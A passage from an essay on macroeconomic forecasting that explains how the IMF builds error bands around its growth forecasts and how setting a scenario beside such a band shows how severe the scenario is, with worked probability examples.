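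By October the assumption for 2026 was $95.74, about three-quarters of the way to the adverse scenario. Yet the forecast for world growth in 2026 was 3.1 percent, the same as in April (Hou 2026, reporting for the Chinese news service Yicai). The IMF credits a boom in technology investment, flexible supply and the use of stockpiles. The adverse scenario described a longer war without an offsetting boom, so the unchanged forecast doesn't refute it, but it shows that a scenario's headline assumption may be a poor guide to the outcome.

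The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) combines the two approaches in a box on the risks around its baseline. One chart shows the uncertainty around the global growth and inflation forecasts. A scenario then shows how trouble in commodity and bond markets could affect GDP and other variables.

The IMF has usually made error bands by running historical data through a model of the world economy to recover past shocks, then drawing from those shocks at random to simulate possible futures. Current news affects the bands mainly through the baseline forecast. In October 2024 the IMF forecast global growth of 3.2 percent for 2025 and put the chance of growth below 2 percent at 17 percent. In April 2025, after the tariff announcements, it cut the forecast to 2.8 percent and raised the chance to 30 percent. If the distribution was normal, the lower forecast alone would have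 raised the chance to about 26 percent, so only about 4 points of the 13-point rise came from a wider or more lopsided range.

Showing a scenario alongside an error band lets readers judge how severe the scenario is. Suppose the baseline for growth is 3.4 percent, the standard deviation is 1 point, and the scenario reduces growth to 2.1 percent. The probability of growth that low or lower is then about 10 percent. This isn't the probability of the scenario, because many other events could also reduce growth that much, but it is more information than the Bank of England's readers had in April.

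The comparison is only as reliable as the band. In January 2020 the IMF forecast world growth of 3.3 percent for the year, but output fell by nearly 3 percent. The October 2024 figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.26 points, which would have given an outcome that bad a probability of roughly one in a million.
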